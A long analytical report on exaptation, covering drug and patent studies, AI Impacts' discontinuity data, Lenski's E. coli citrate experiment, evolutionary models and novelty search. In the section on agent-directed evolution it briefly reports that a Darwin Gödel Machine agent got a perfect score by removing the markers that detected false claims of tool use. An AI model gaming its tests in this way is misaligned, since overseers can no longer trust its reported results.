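All the citation studies assume that a technology that moves to a new field has probably acquired a new function. But a citation from another patent class may reflect only recombination, as when an aeroplane patent cites an engine patent, and citation counts can't distinguish that from exaptation. The studies also miss any technology that acquires a new function without leaving its field.

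The drug study provides the only direct check on the assumption, because it both measured distance and examined the uses themselves. It judged 71% of new uses in a different broad class of disease to be exaptive, but only 19% of those in a different subclass of the same class. However, 9% of the exaptive uses it found were in the same subclass as the original use. Crossing a boundary is therefore some evidence of a new function, but how much depends on how the classification's designers drew the boundaries.

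These error rates may not apply to patents, where a class can contain many different functions. So the true share of reuse that is exaptation could be higher or lower than the average of 0.29 in Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing's sample. Researchers could estimate it by reading a few hundred randomly chosen citations, some that cross classes and some that don't, and recording how often the function changed.

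Some cases would remain unclear even after closer reading. Andriani and colleagues say that most of the exaptations they found rely on the same underlying phenomenon as the original use, so a drug may act in much the same way when it treats a different disease. Similarly, Wallace calculated how electrons behave in a single layer of carbon as a step towards understanding graphite, and graphene researchers later used the same calculation to describe that layer as a material in its own right.

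The drug figures are still the most useful for a forecaster, because they come from following a list of products forward in time. About 45% of the drugs gained at least one exaptive use, so someone with a dozen new drugs could have been fairly confident that a few of them would. Predicting the number of such uses would have been much harder, because the distribution is compatible with a power law, in which a few extreme cases can account for much of the total and the average may not stabilize even in a larger sample. The drug that gained the most new uses after 1962 had just been taken off the market at that time.

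## Whether a change of function brings a sudden jump

Thalidomide gained many medical uses after 1962, although the molecule never changed. A technology's range of uses can therefore grow quickly while its measured performance stays the same. Performance can also jump without any new use. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years.

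Economic effect can also jump, and this need not coincide with a jump in uses or performance. The claim that exaptation causes sudden change could be about any of the three, and each needs its own evidence.

### Levinthal's account of radio

The best-known version of the claim is mainly about economic effect. In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, Levinthal (1998) wanted to explain how technological change can look both gradual and abrupt. He borrowed the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed in 1972. They argued that most species change very little for most of their existence, and that evolution happens mainly in short periods when new species split off. These periods are short on a geological timescale, so a change that looks instantaneous in the fossil record could have taken thousands of years.

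A new species can begin without a dramatic mutation, when a small group becomes separated and faces different conditions. Ganzaroli and Pilotti note that an unusual trait spreads more easily in a small population, because interbreeding in a large one tends to pull traits back towards the average.

Levinthal argues that the equivalent event in technology is applying an existing technology to a new field. The technology changes little at that point. But buyers in the new field want different things and may have more money to spend, so engineers develop the technology quickly in a new direction. It may later become good enough to enter other fields and displace the older technologies there.

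Levinthal's example is wireless communication. In the 1880s Heinrich Hertz built laboratory equipment to produce and detect electromagnetic waves, and it only had to work across a room. Guglielmo Marconi and others turned such equipment into a wireless telegraph, whose customers, including shipping companies and navies, needed it to work over long distances. Sending speech also required a steady wave instead of the bursts that a spark produced. Engineers had therefore been improving radio for decades before Westinghouse cheaply adapted existing equipment into a set for the public. The equipment developed gradually, even though broadcasting seemed to arrive suddenly around 1920.

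Adner and Levinthal, in *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies*, extend the argument to the internet and say that radical change "typically" begins with a move to a new field rather than a technical breakthrough, but two famous successes aren't enough to show that this is typical.

Ganzaroli and Pilotti object that Levinthal doesn't explain where the new fields come from. They think exaptations help create these fields, and they call exaptation a source of discontinuous change, meaning a change in the forces that shape a technology. Such a change could leave every performance trend intact for years.

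### Turning a jump into years

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in performance itself, to get a baseline for judging whether AI might progress abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. The researchers collected suggested examples of abrupt progress, found measures with historical data, and compared each new record with the one expected from past progress.

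They measured each jump as the years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, minus the time since the last record. If the last record was 600 units five years ago and progress had been running at two units a year, a new record of 800 would be a 95-year discontinuity, because 100 years of progress had taken five. They counted jumps of more than ten years, called those of at least a century "large", and called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to fall well outside it.

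Of the 88 discontinuities found, 39 were large, and 14 of those were also robust. Ten events caused those 14, since one event can affect several trends.

The number of years depends heavily on how the researchers extended the earlier trend. They compared the *Great Eastern* with the largest British warships. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity at a definite date and was closer to the warships' actual growth. The choice of measure matters too. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures standing at the time.

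Sparse records can also make fast, gradual progress look like a jump. Suppose a technology improves by one unit a year and then begins improving by 20. With yearly records, the first new figure would be 20 units higher than the last, a 19-year discontinuity. With one record a decade, it could be 200 units higher, a 190-year discontinuity. The rapid adaptation that Levinthal describes could therefore register as a large jump even if the technology never improved suddenly.

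### How common large jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large and robust discontinuity. This is much too high as an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain one. They call their results a loose upper bound, though they may have missed some jumps in trends they followed for only part of their history.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds "big" discontinuities in 12 of a separate list of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of these would prove large and robust on closer inspection, which gives four in 50, or 8%. The assumption is reasonable, since ten of the 29 events that caused large jumps in AI Impacts' data caused robust ones. The post suggests that 8% may still be too high.

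The trends that AI Impacts studied averaged about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year. If the risk were constant, a trend would have about a 1% chance of one in a decade and a 5% chance in 50 years. The bias in the choice of trends also affects these figures. They are averages over long periods, and most of the discontinuities came after 1800, when records were better and progress was faster.

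Large jumps were rare but accounted for 14% of total progress in the average trend. This is compatible with Farmer and Lafond's finding that cost trends are useful for forecasting, because a method can work in most years and still fail badly in a few.

### The ten largest clear cases

Grace (2020) describes the ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* but doesn't sort them by whether a change of function came first. The last column below is this report's own classification, based mostly on her descriptions, and several of the answers are debatable. The sizes come from AI Impacts.

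| Event | Jump in years | Did a change of function come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Over 1,000 | No, it was a much taller tomb |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About 400 | No, it was a much larger passenger ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | No, telegraphs already carried messages on land |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | Only for the ship that laid the cable |
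| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | Doubtful, a gun with an unusual purpose |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Partly, the aircraft was a modified bomber |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Over 100 | No, it was a longer bridge |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 | No, engineers designed them as explosives |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 | No, it was a longer-range weapon |
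| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor, 1987 | 140 | No, it superconducted at a higher temperature |

The transatlantic flight comes closest to an exaptation. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, averaging around four times the speed of the fastest liner. But turning a bomber into a long-distance aircraft didn't make it fast. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, and liners didn't average that until about 1909. If the Wrights' aeroplane could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes then improved for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so. When one could, the record rose suddenly because it reflected all of that improvement at once.

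AI Impacts also includes the flight in its trend for carrying military payloads across the Atlantic, and the figure of 351 years comes from that trend. Bombers are built to carry military payloads, so the flight involves a change of function only in the other trend.

The *Great Eastern* changed function only after its jump in size. Its owners sold it in 1864, and it went on to lay the second transatlantic telegraph cable. Grace doubts the project strictly needed such a large ship, since smaller ones had laid the first cable, though the second was about twice as heavy.

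Nuclear weapons could count as an exaptation of uranium, which manufacturers had earlier used to colour glass, but this change of function does little to explain why explosives improved so abruptly. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. They released a kind of energy that chemical explosives don't use, needed a critical mass of material to work at all, and came out of a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

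The Paris Gun fits Levinthal's argument better than its "doubtful" suggests. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and accepted a small shell, poor accuracy and a barrel that wore out quickly. Its shells rose about 25 miles, but altitude was an effect of the gun rather than its function. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, a new demand caused the jump. (She puts the previous altitude record at about one mile, but AI Impacts lists a balloon at 7,280 metres in 1803, so her figure probably applies only to guns.)

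On this classification, none of the ten jumps is a clear case of exaptation. A looser test that counted any arrival in a new field of use would add both telegraph cables and the flight. A list of record-breaking events is also likely to miss exaptations, because a technology that gains a new use is often judged by a new measure rather than an old one. The ten cases show that large jumps often happen without exaptation, but they can't show how often exaptation causes jumps.

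### Features and overall performance

AI Impacts found far more discontinuities, or sudden jumps, in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including two large ones. The six trends in overall product performance, a small sample, averaged 0.3, and none had a large one.

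This may be because engineers have less incentive to push a secondary feature to its limit. Someone who suddenly wants more of it can then make a large gain at once by sacrificing other things, as the builders of the Paris Gun did. Grace asks whether jumps are rarer in measures that people put more effort into improving, but leaves the question open. If they are, a new use could cause a jump in a feature that earlier users neglected, while measures that people had always cared about would continue to improve smoothly.

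An innovation can also be very important without causing a jump in the obvious measure. The researchers expected penicillin to have caused a jump in the treatment of syphilis, but they found none equal to more than ten years of progress in American deaths or cases. This was apparently because an effective drug already existed, and penicillin's main advantage was being much less unpleasant to take. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per kilogram but not clearly in energy per dollar.

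### Bursts in industries, languages and looms

Studies of whole industries have also found uneven progress. In a 1990 study, the management scholars Anderson and Tushman examined the American cement and glass industries over most of a century and the American minicomputer industry from 1958 to 1982. They divided each history into breakthroughs, "eras of ferment" in which rival designs competed, and calmer periods after one design became standard. Most technical progress happened during the eras of ferment. The original version of a breakthrough never became the standard design, and sales always peaked after a standard had emerged.

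This supports Levinthal's claim that much of the work comes after the initial event, but not his claim that the event is a technology's move to a new use. Cement was a building material before and after each breakthrough. Anderson and Tushman also defined their industries by product, so they were unlikely to see a technology leave one industry and develop quickly in another.

New uses mattered more in the history of programming languages. Valverde and Solé (2015), in *Punctuated equilibrium in the large-scale evolution of programming languages*, used network models to reconstruct which languages descended from which. New languages appeared in bursts, when programmers combined features of several earlier languages, and the bursts were connected with new technological and social niches. This partly supports Levinthal, though the new designs came from recombination. The evidence also concerns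 how many kinds of language people created, not how well any of them worked.

Buckley, Kopp and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, compared looms and languages among the Kra-Dai peoples of southern China and Southeast Asia, where families pass on both. They recorded which of 216 features each of 29 looms had, such as a beam for the finished cloth, and which words for 90 basic concepts were related across about 100 languages. They then estimated family trees, testing models in which the rate of change was the same on every branch and others in which it could vary. Languages changed smoothly, while looms changed in bursts separated by long periods of little change.

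The comparison with languages makes it less likely that the bursts in looms merely reflect migrations or the way families teach their children. But looms wove cloth throughout, so the bursts didn't require a new function. Some bursts may result from counting features, since putting an old body-tensioned loom into a frame could change several features at once. The comparison also included far fewer looms than languages.

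Bursts of technological change don't require a better design. *Punctuated evolution*, an article in Ellipse, the magazine of a Barcelona research park, describes simulations suggesting that people can produce bursts by copying one another. A long quiet period followed by a burst is therefore weak evidence of exaptation unless someone can identify the new use and show that it came before the burst.

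### What a forecaster should watch

Exaptation predicts a wider range of uses more reliably than it predicts a jump in an existing measure. A measure may still jump later if a technology refined in one field becomes good enough to compete in another. Four of the ten large jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where telegraphs and aeroplanes overtook ships and a missile overtook aeroplanes. Tracking ships alone would have given no warning of the first three.

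The missile shows how much warning the right trend can give. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a certain speed to travel a certain distance. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees covers a distance R at a ground speed of:

speed = √(gR/2)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For 1,600 miles (about 2,575 kilometres), the speed is about 3,550 metres per second (6,900 knots). Grace gives about 7,000 knots. In AI Impacts' data, an aeroplane set the previous record of 288 knots in 1945. Unless aeroplanes became much faster first, the earliest missile to cross the Atlantic was therefore bound to break the record by a huge margin. A forecaster could have calculated the minimum size of the jump in advance and estimated its date from the growing range of rockets.

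The rate of progress after a new technology arrives may matter more than the first jump. At least 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and sparse records could produce some of the overlap. But land-speed records began rising much faster without a large jump. They had been rising by 1.8 miles an hour a year until drivers began using jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft, and then rose by 164 miles an hour a year. No single record was more than ten years ahead of the long-run linear trend.

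Someone looking for such changes could list the technologies improving faster than the current leader, then ask what keeps each out of the field. Limited range, for example, kept aeroplanes off Atlantic routes. Like any use of trend lines, this method works only for results that people already measure.

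## How technological change differs from biological evolution

Biologists can test claims about exaptation by freezing a population of bacteria, thawing it years later and letting it evolve again, but historians of technology can't repeat the 1940s to see whether Raytheon would still develop the microwave oven. The biologists' results help explain technological change only if it is similar enough to biological evolution.

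The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that treating innovations as chance mutations leaves them unexplained, because people innovate on purpose (quoted in Carignani, 2018, *An Evolutionary Perspective of Radical Innovation*). She added that firms imitate each other's successes, whereas organisms do not pass on acquired abilities to their offspring.

### The mechanisms compared

| | Animals | Bacteria | Technology |
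|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and mixing of parents' genes | Random mutation and genes from other cells | Mostly deliberate changes, plus accidents |
| Inheritance | From parents | From the parent cell, sometimes from unrelated cells | From any design that people can study or buy |
| What spreads | Whatever leaves more descendants | Whatever leaves more descendants | Whatever engineers choose, managers fund and buyers pay for |
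| Testing before building | None | None | Calculations, models and prototypes |
| Copying across lineages | Rare | Common | Routine, though patents and secrecy limit it |

Mutations are random in the sense that they occur whether or not they would help, whereas engineers usually change a design because they expect the change to help. Engineers can also reject a bad design before building it, but selection can act on a mutation only once a living organism carries it.

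Animals don't genetically inherit what their parents learned. The naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that offspring could inherit abilities their parents acquired, so biologists call such inheritance Lamarckian. Technological change looks Lamarckian because an engineer who improves an engine can pass the improvement directly to whoever builds the next one.

People can also keep working on an unprofitable technology, as Edison did with the office phonograph. Such persistence is much less likely in evolution. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, most populations are likely to follow only those sequences of mutations in which no step is harmful.

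Unlike an extinct animal, a design that disappears from the market can return if the instructions for making it survive. Thalidomide was withdrawn from sale, but it gained most of its uses after 1962 because chemists still knew how to make it.

### Unused abilities in metabolism

A cell's metabolism is a network of chemical reactions that turns food into the substances the cell needs. In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) asked how often a network that can sustain a cell on one food can also sustain it on others. In *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, Hosseini and Wagner (2016) point out that individual examples can't answer this question because it is about what a whole system could do.

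Barve and Wagner started with the metabolic network of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and a list of more than 5,000 known reactions. Their program added and removed reactions at random, rejecting any change that left the network unable to sustain life on glucose. After many steps, the network was random except for this ability. The researchers then calculated whether it could make all 63 of *E. coli*'s essential building blocks from each of 49 other foods.

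Barve and Wagner did this for 500 networks, and 96% could live on at least one other food. The average was 4.86 other foods, and 37% could live on six or more. Barve and Wagner then repeated the procedure, requiring each of the other foods in turn. Networks that had to live on acetate could also use 9.75 other foods on average, while those that had to live on adenosine could use only 0.27.

Networks with more reactions had more of these extra abilities. This supports Dew and colleagues' argument that complex things have many effects that nobody selected. The extra abilities were also partly predictable, because they often involved foods that cells process in similar ways.

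Wagner overstated the result when he claimed, in a Santa Fe Institute news item (2013), that the work shows exaptations outnumbering adaptations several-fold. The researchers required each network to have one ability and counted how many of 49 others it also had, so a longer list could have produced a higher ratio. They also counted potential exaptations, which no organism had yet used. Outside researchers were more cautious, telling Quanta Magazine (2013) that the study was a first step towards measuring exaptation's contribution, at least in this system.

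*Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* argues for a larger role for adaptation. In its simulations, bacteria evolved complex metabolic pathways one reaction at a time, and each reaction let them use a new food. In a laboratory test, E. coli that had evolved to use one new food evolved to use another much more easily. These results are evidence that complex pathways can evolve without long periods of useless change. They are still consistent with reuse, because reactions that evolved for the first food could later help with the second.

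Barve and Wagner also assumed that every food could enter the cell, which requires a suitable transporter protein. They think this assumption is less of a problem because 84% of E. coli's transporters can carry more than one substance. But a missing transporter can delay a new ability for a long time.

### How E. coli came to use citrate

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment with twelve initially identical populations of *E. coli* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008, *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*). Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, where it goes through between six and seven generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations. The populations have now passed 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*.

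The flasks contain a little glucose and about twelve times as much citrate. E. coli can't normally live on citrate when oxygen is present, because it makes the necessary transporter only when oxygen is absent. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) explain in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the large amount of citrate comes from a 1950 recipe, where it made penicillin more lethal in a procedure for isolating certain mutants. Later laboratories used the recipe for other work without changing the amount.

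The populations adapted to these conditions very regularly. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* reports that a typical population's fitness rose by about 70% over 50,000 generations, and that any two populations typically differed in fitness by only a few percent. A forecaster could have extended that trend with some confidence, but could not have predicted from it that one population would begin using citrate after about 31,000 generations.

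Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced the new ability to a duplicated stretch of 2,933 DNA letters. The duplication put a copy of the transporter gene next to a different promoter, a piece of DNA that controls when a gene is active. This promoter works when oxygen is present, so the cell began making its existing transporter in conditions where it hadn't before.

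Blount and colleagues call this an exaptation. The transporter still carried citrate into the cell, but the promoter had previously controlled a different gene. As with the magnetron, whether this counts as an exaptation depends on the level of description.

To test the explanation, the researchers put one copy of the rearranged DNA into a strain that couldn't use citrate. The strain gained the ability, but barely. After the glucose ran out, it took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, although Lenski's procedure moved the bacteria to a new flask every 24 hours. Even so, the modified bacteria had a 1% advantage over the unmodified ones. When they added many copies of the DNA, the bacteria grew on citrate about as well as a strain from generation 33,000.

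The original population followed a similar course. Its citrate users used citrate very poorly at generation 31,500, but by 33,000 they had improved enough for the whole population to grow several-fold. Some had acquired extra copies of the rearranged DNA. Leon and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a mutation that activated a second transporter, which brings back a substance that the cell exports in exchange for citrate.

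This refinement took about 1,500 generations, or less than eight months, after a wait of some 31,000 generations. For the microwave oven, refinement took longer than the wait for a suitable tube. Wagner (2020) points out that exaptations differ greatly in how much change they need. Turning a forelimb into a bat's wing requires a great deal, while some proteins that protect bacteria against one antibiotic already work against others with no genetic change.

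### Why citrate use took so long

Blount and colleagues describe experiments that restarted evolution from 270 bacteria frozen at different times. Only 13 of these produced descendants that could use citrate, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. This suggested that earlier mutations had made this ability more likely to evolve.

Leon and colleagues put the rearranged DNA into older strains. It seemed to give the original ancestor a fitness advantage of about 1%, though this was close to the smallest difference they could measure. But it was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20%.

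Researchers conclude that early citrate users would have lost out to bacteria with better mutations for using glucose. Some lineages then adapted to glucose in ways that made the first step towards citrate use harmful. Citrate use could become established only after further mutations made that step beneficial again and competition over glucose slowed. Adaptation to an existing function can therefore delay an exaptation, even when the necessary part is already there.

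A different procedure produced citrate users much sooner. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) selected for them directly. In some flasks they used Lenski's ancestral strain and his concentrations of glucose and citrate, but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily. That strain produced citrate users within 63 days. Across all flasks and strains they isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some of which had acquired the first necessary mutations within 12 generations. A strain without the transporter gene produced none.

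The longer interval probably mattered because bacteria that need 60 hours to start growing on citrate can benefit from it in a week but not in a day. Van Hofwegen and colleagues seem to be right that the long wait was due in large part to Lenski's procedure. They also say that no new gene function evolved, but whether that is true depends on how one defines a function. Even if it is true, citrate use could still be an exaptation, since exaptation always starts with something that already exists.

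### Bacteria as a model for technology

Carignani replies to Penrose that earlier writers compared technology with the wrong organisms. Animals inherit genes from their parents, so their family trees mostly branch, while technologies have tangled family trees because engineers borrow parts from unrelated machines. Bacteria similarly pick up genes from other cells, a process called horizontal gene transfer. The microbiologist Carl Woese argued that this process was the main force in the evolution of early cells, before separate species existed.

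Carignani compares gene transfer to the movement of a module from one industry to another. Such movement can make technology look Lamarckian, because a firm that seems to have developed a new ability may have adopted a module that already worked elsewhere. It can also make change look sudden, as in Levinthal's account of radio.

The comparison fits Barve and Wagner's model well. Bacteria can gain new reactions through horizontal gene transfer (Matias Rodrigues and Wagner, 2009, *Evolutionary Plasticity and Innovations in Complex Metabolic Reaction Networks*), and the model's program added reactions in much the same way. Lenski's populations are a poorer match for technology, because an industry can usually learn from other people's products. Some of E. coli's relatives can use citrate in the presence of oxygen, but none of them were in the flasks to supply a gene.

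However, horizontal gene transfer answers only half of Penrose's objection, because it provides a biological counterpart to copying but not to deliberate copying. It also does not necessarily involve exaptation. A gene that protects one bacterium against an antibiotic usually protects the bacterium that receives it too, so many transfers are closer to recombination than to exaptation.

### Evolution with learning and deliberate search

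Lo and Zhao (2026) quantify some of these differences in a draft theoretical paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. They compare Darwinian evolution with a Lamarckian version, in which individuals pass on what they learn, and with what they call agent-directed evolution, in which an AI system generates variants of itself, keeps the best and decides how many to try.

In their model, every individual chooses between two actions, and only one of them succeeds in each generation. Those who choose it reproduce and the others leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a family line grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose that action. Choosing it with some other frequency, f, costs the line an average amount of logarithmic growth per generation:

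loss = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If p changes from 0.4 to 0.6, individuals who still behave as if it were 0.4 lose about 0.081 per generation. Lo and Zhao assume that one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, then ask how long the population's loss takes to fall to 1% of its initial value.

Under Darwinian evolution, this takes about 145 generations on average. The better-adapted individuals start out rare, and their number relative to the others grows by about 8.4% per generation, so they need roughly 114 of those generations to become as numerous as the others.

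In the Lamarckian version, each generation's learning closes 10% of the remaining gap between the old behaviour and the best one. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so reducing the loss to 1% of its initial value means reducing the gap to a tenth. Since 0.9^22 is about 0.1, this takes 22 generations.

Agent-directed evolution takes only 6.2 generations. In each generation, the system tries one variant, which closes a random share of the gap, up to half, and learning then closes 10% of the rest. Trying ten variants instead of one reduces the time to 3.9 generations. The improvement is limited because even the best variant can close at most half the gap.

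This ranking depends on the assumed learning rate. If learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, which is longer than evolution without learning. Slow learners improve just enough to make it harder for better-adapted individuals to replace them.

Lo and Zhao also show that a search with the wrong target approaches it just as quickly, and that trying more variants only gets it there sooner. If the evaluator in the example above favours a frequency of 0.55 instead of 0.6, the remaining loss is only about 0.005 per generation. Natural selection would eventually correct the error, but because the loss is so small, the better-adapted minority would need roughly 1,800 generations to catch up.

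The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code, provides a real example of a faulty evaluation. One agent was tested for falsely claiming to have used software tools. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims.

Lo and Zhao's model is useful for comparing mechanisms but a poor basis for forecasting AI. A generation stands for one cycle of improvement, which could last an hour or a year. The best behaviour exists from the start, every variant moves towards the target, and mutation never introduces anything new. The system's ability to learn and search also stays fixed, so it doesn't get better at improving itself. Lo and Zhao leave that kind of self-improvement for later research. The model also cannot represent exaptation, because the set of possible actions never changes.

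### Does foresight break the analogy?

Penrose was right that purpose makes a large difference when people know what they want. Van Hofwegen and colleagues wanted bacteria that could use citrate, and by choosing suitable conditions they got them in weeks, whereas Lenski's population had taken more than a decade. Choosing the conditions greatly sped up the use of a transporter gene that the bacteria already had, but it couldn't make up for the gene if it was missing.

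The evidence that foresight also finds unknown functions is weaker. Barve and Wagner's calculations revealed abilities that their program hadn't selected for, before any organism used them. But they had to supply a list of foods to test, so they found new abilities for each network rather than functions that nobody had thought of. Similarly, Edison listed music among the uses of the phonograph, though he didn't expect it to be the main one.

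People have often found an unexpected function while looking for something else. Van Hofwegen and colleagues recount that in 1982 the biologist Barry Hall tried to evolve E. coli that could live on phenyl-arabinose. After 14 days the bacteria were multiplying, but they were living on the citrate in the flask. Doctors discovered iproniazid's effect on mood similarly, through a deliberate experiment with a different aim.

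A few remembered cases can't show how often foresight succeeds. A better test would be to have engineers list and rank possible uses for a new material, then check the lists against the material's actual uses decades later. They would need to rank the uses because anyone can include the right answer by listing enough of them.

People can preserve an effect even when they don't foresee a use for it, until somebody finds one. If bacteria with a weak ability to use citrate appeared early in Lenski's experiment, they probably died out before the ability could improve. A chemist who notices a weak effect can write it down, and another chemist can return to it years later.

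## Whether distant goals are reached by aiming at them

Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected for bacteria that could use citrate and got them within weeks, but the bacteria they started with were only a few mutations away from that ability. Some researchers in evolutionary computation, who breed computer programs to solve problems, argue that selecting for a goal works less well the more distant the goal is. The strongest version of their argument is that reaching an ambitious goal depends on intermediate steps that people took for other purposes, so anyone who aims directly at the goal will fail.

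A search for a goal needs some measure of progress. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that such measures often fail to reward the stepping stones to the goal. They give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the measure becomes less informative as the goal becomes more ambitious. Someone who wanted an electronic computer in 1850 could have ranked inventions by how fast they calculated. That ranking would have favoured better mechanical calculators and given no credit to better vacuum pumps, which manufacturers later needed to make vacuum tubes.

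A 2013 blog post, *The Singularitarian's burden*, applied this idea to the singularity, its term for the transformation that an intelligence explosion might bring. The author, who worked on using game graphics chips for other kinds of computing, expected that until AI was near human level, developing reusable technology would be more productive than deliberately trying to engineer the singularity. The author thought AI was unlikely to reach that level before 2025 and might take until 2060. The post gave examples, including the magnetron, but no test of the claim, and the author admitted to having studied no biology after the tenth grade.

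### Rewards for simpler functions

Lenski, who ran the long experiment on bacteria, has also studied evolution inside a computer. *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, which he published with Ofria and other colleagues in 2003, describes populations of 3,600 short programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. The programs competed for processing time and got more if they could perform any of nine logical functions. The hardest function, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processing time by 32, while the simplest functions doubled it. The original program could copy itself but couldn't perform any of the nine functions.

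When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, 23 of 50 populations (46%) evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did, although those populations went through more programs, averaging about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million. The true success rate when only EQU is rewarded could still be a few per cent, but it is clearly far below 46%. Arthur and Polak got the same result with circuits when they removed the simpler functions from their list.

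The evolution of EQU did not depend on any single simpler function. The researchers also ran ten populations in each of 36 environments that did not reward one or two of the simpler functions. EQU still evolved in 124 of those 360 populations, or 34%, and the difference from 46% could be due to chance.

EQU evolved largely from code that already did something else. In the population studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler functions. This looks like exaptation, followed in most populations by some loss of the older functions.

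In the same population, one mutation on the way to EQU destroyed a simple function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried it, and the next mutation in that line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU. A search that rejected every harmful mutation would have missed those routes, though it might have found others.

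The programs were not aiming at EQU. Most of the reward was for the eight simpler functions, which together multiplied a program's processing time by about a million. But the researchers had chosen functions of the same general kind as EQU and set rewards that rose with difficulty. Two bits match if both are 1 or if neither is, and the simpler functions included "both" and "neither". Someone who wanted programs to evolve EQU would have chosen much the same functions and rewards.

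Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good answer to their question of whether mutation and selection can produce complex features at all. For technology, though, the result supports well-chosen adaptation as much as exaptation, because a research manager who sets graded milestones on the way to a goal also rewards intermediate steps. A better test of the two explanations would reward functions as difficult as the simpler eight but of no obvious help with EQU.

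### Searching a maze for novelty

Lehman and Stanley tested the claim against objectives more directly, by removing the objective. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version of the experiment, networks scored higher the closer the robot finished to the goal in a straight line. In another, which they call novelty search, networks scored higher if the robot finished somewhere that few earlier robots had. The novelty score is:

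novelty = (1/k) × (sum of the distances to the k nearest earlier results)

In the maze, the researchers measured a robot's novelty as the average squared distance between its finishing point and those of the k earlier robots that finished nearest to it. If k is 3 and those robots finished 1, 2 and 3 units away, the novelty is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A robot that crashes in a new corner therefore scores well even if the corner is far from the goal.

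Both mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal. The researchers also ran a version that chose networks at random. The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 40 runs | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard, 40 runs | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard with two outer walls removed, 100 runs | 5 | 2 | Not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, about a third of the 56,334 needed when aiming at the goal. In the hard maze, aiming at the goal was no better than choosing at random. Lehman and Stanley also report that novelty search evolved better walking controllers for a two-legged robot.

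Goal-directed search did badly in the hard maze because it used a bad measure of progress, not necessarily because it had a goal. If the score had been the walking distance through the corridors, a dead end beside the goal would have counted as far away, and the search would have had a reliable guide. But calculating that distance requires a map, and defenders of novelty search can fairly reply that nobody has a map to a really distant goal.

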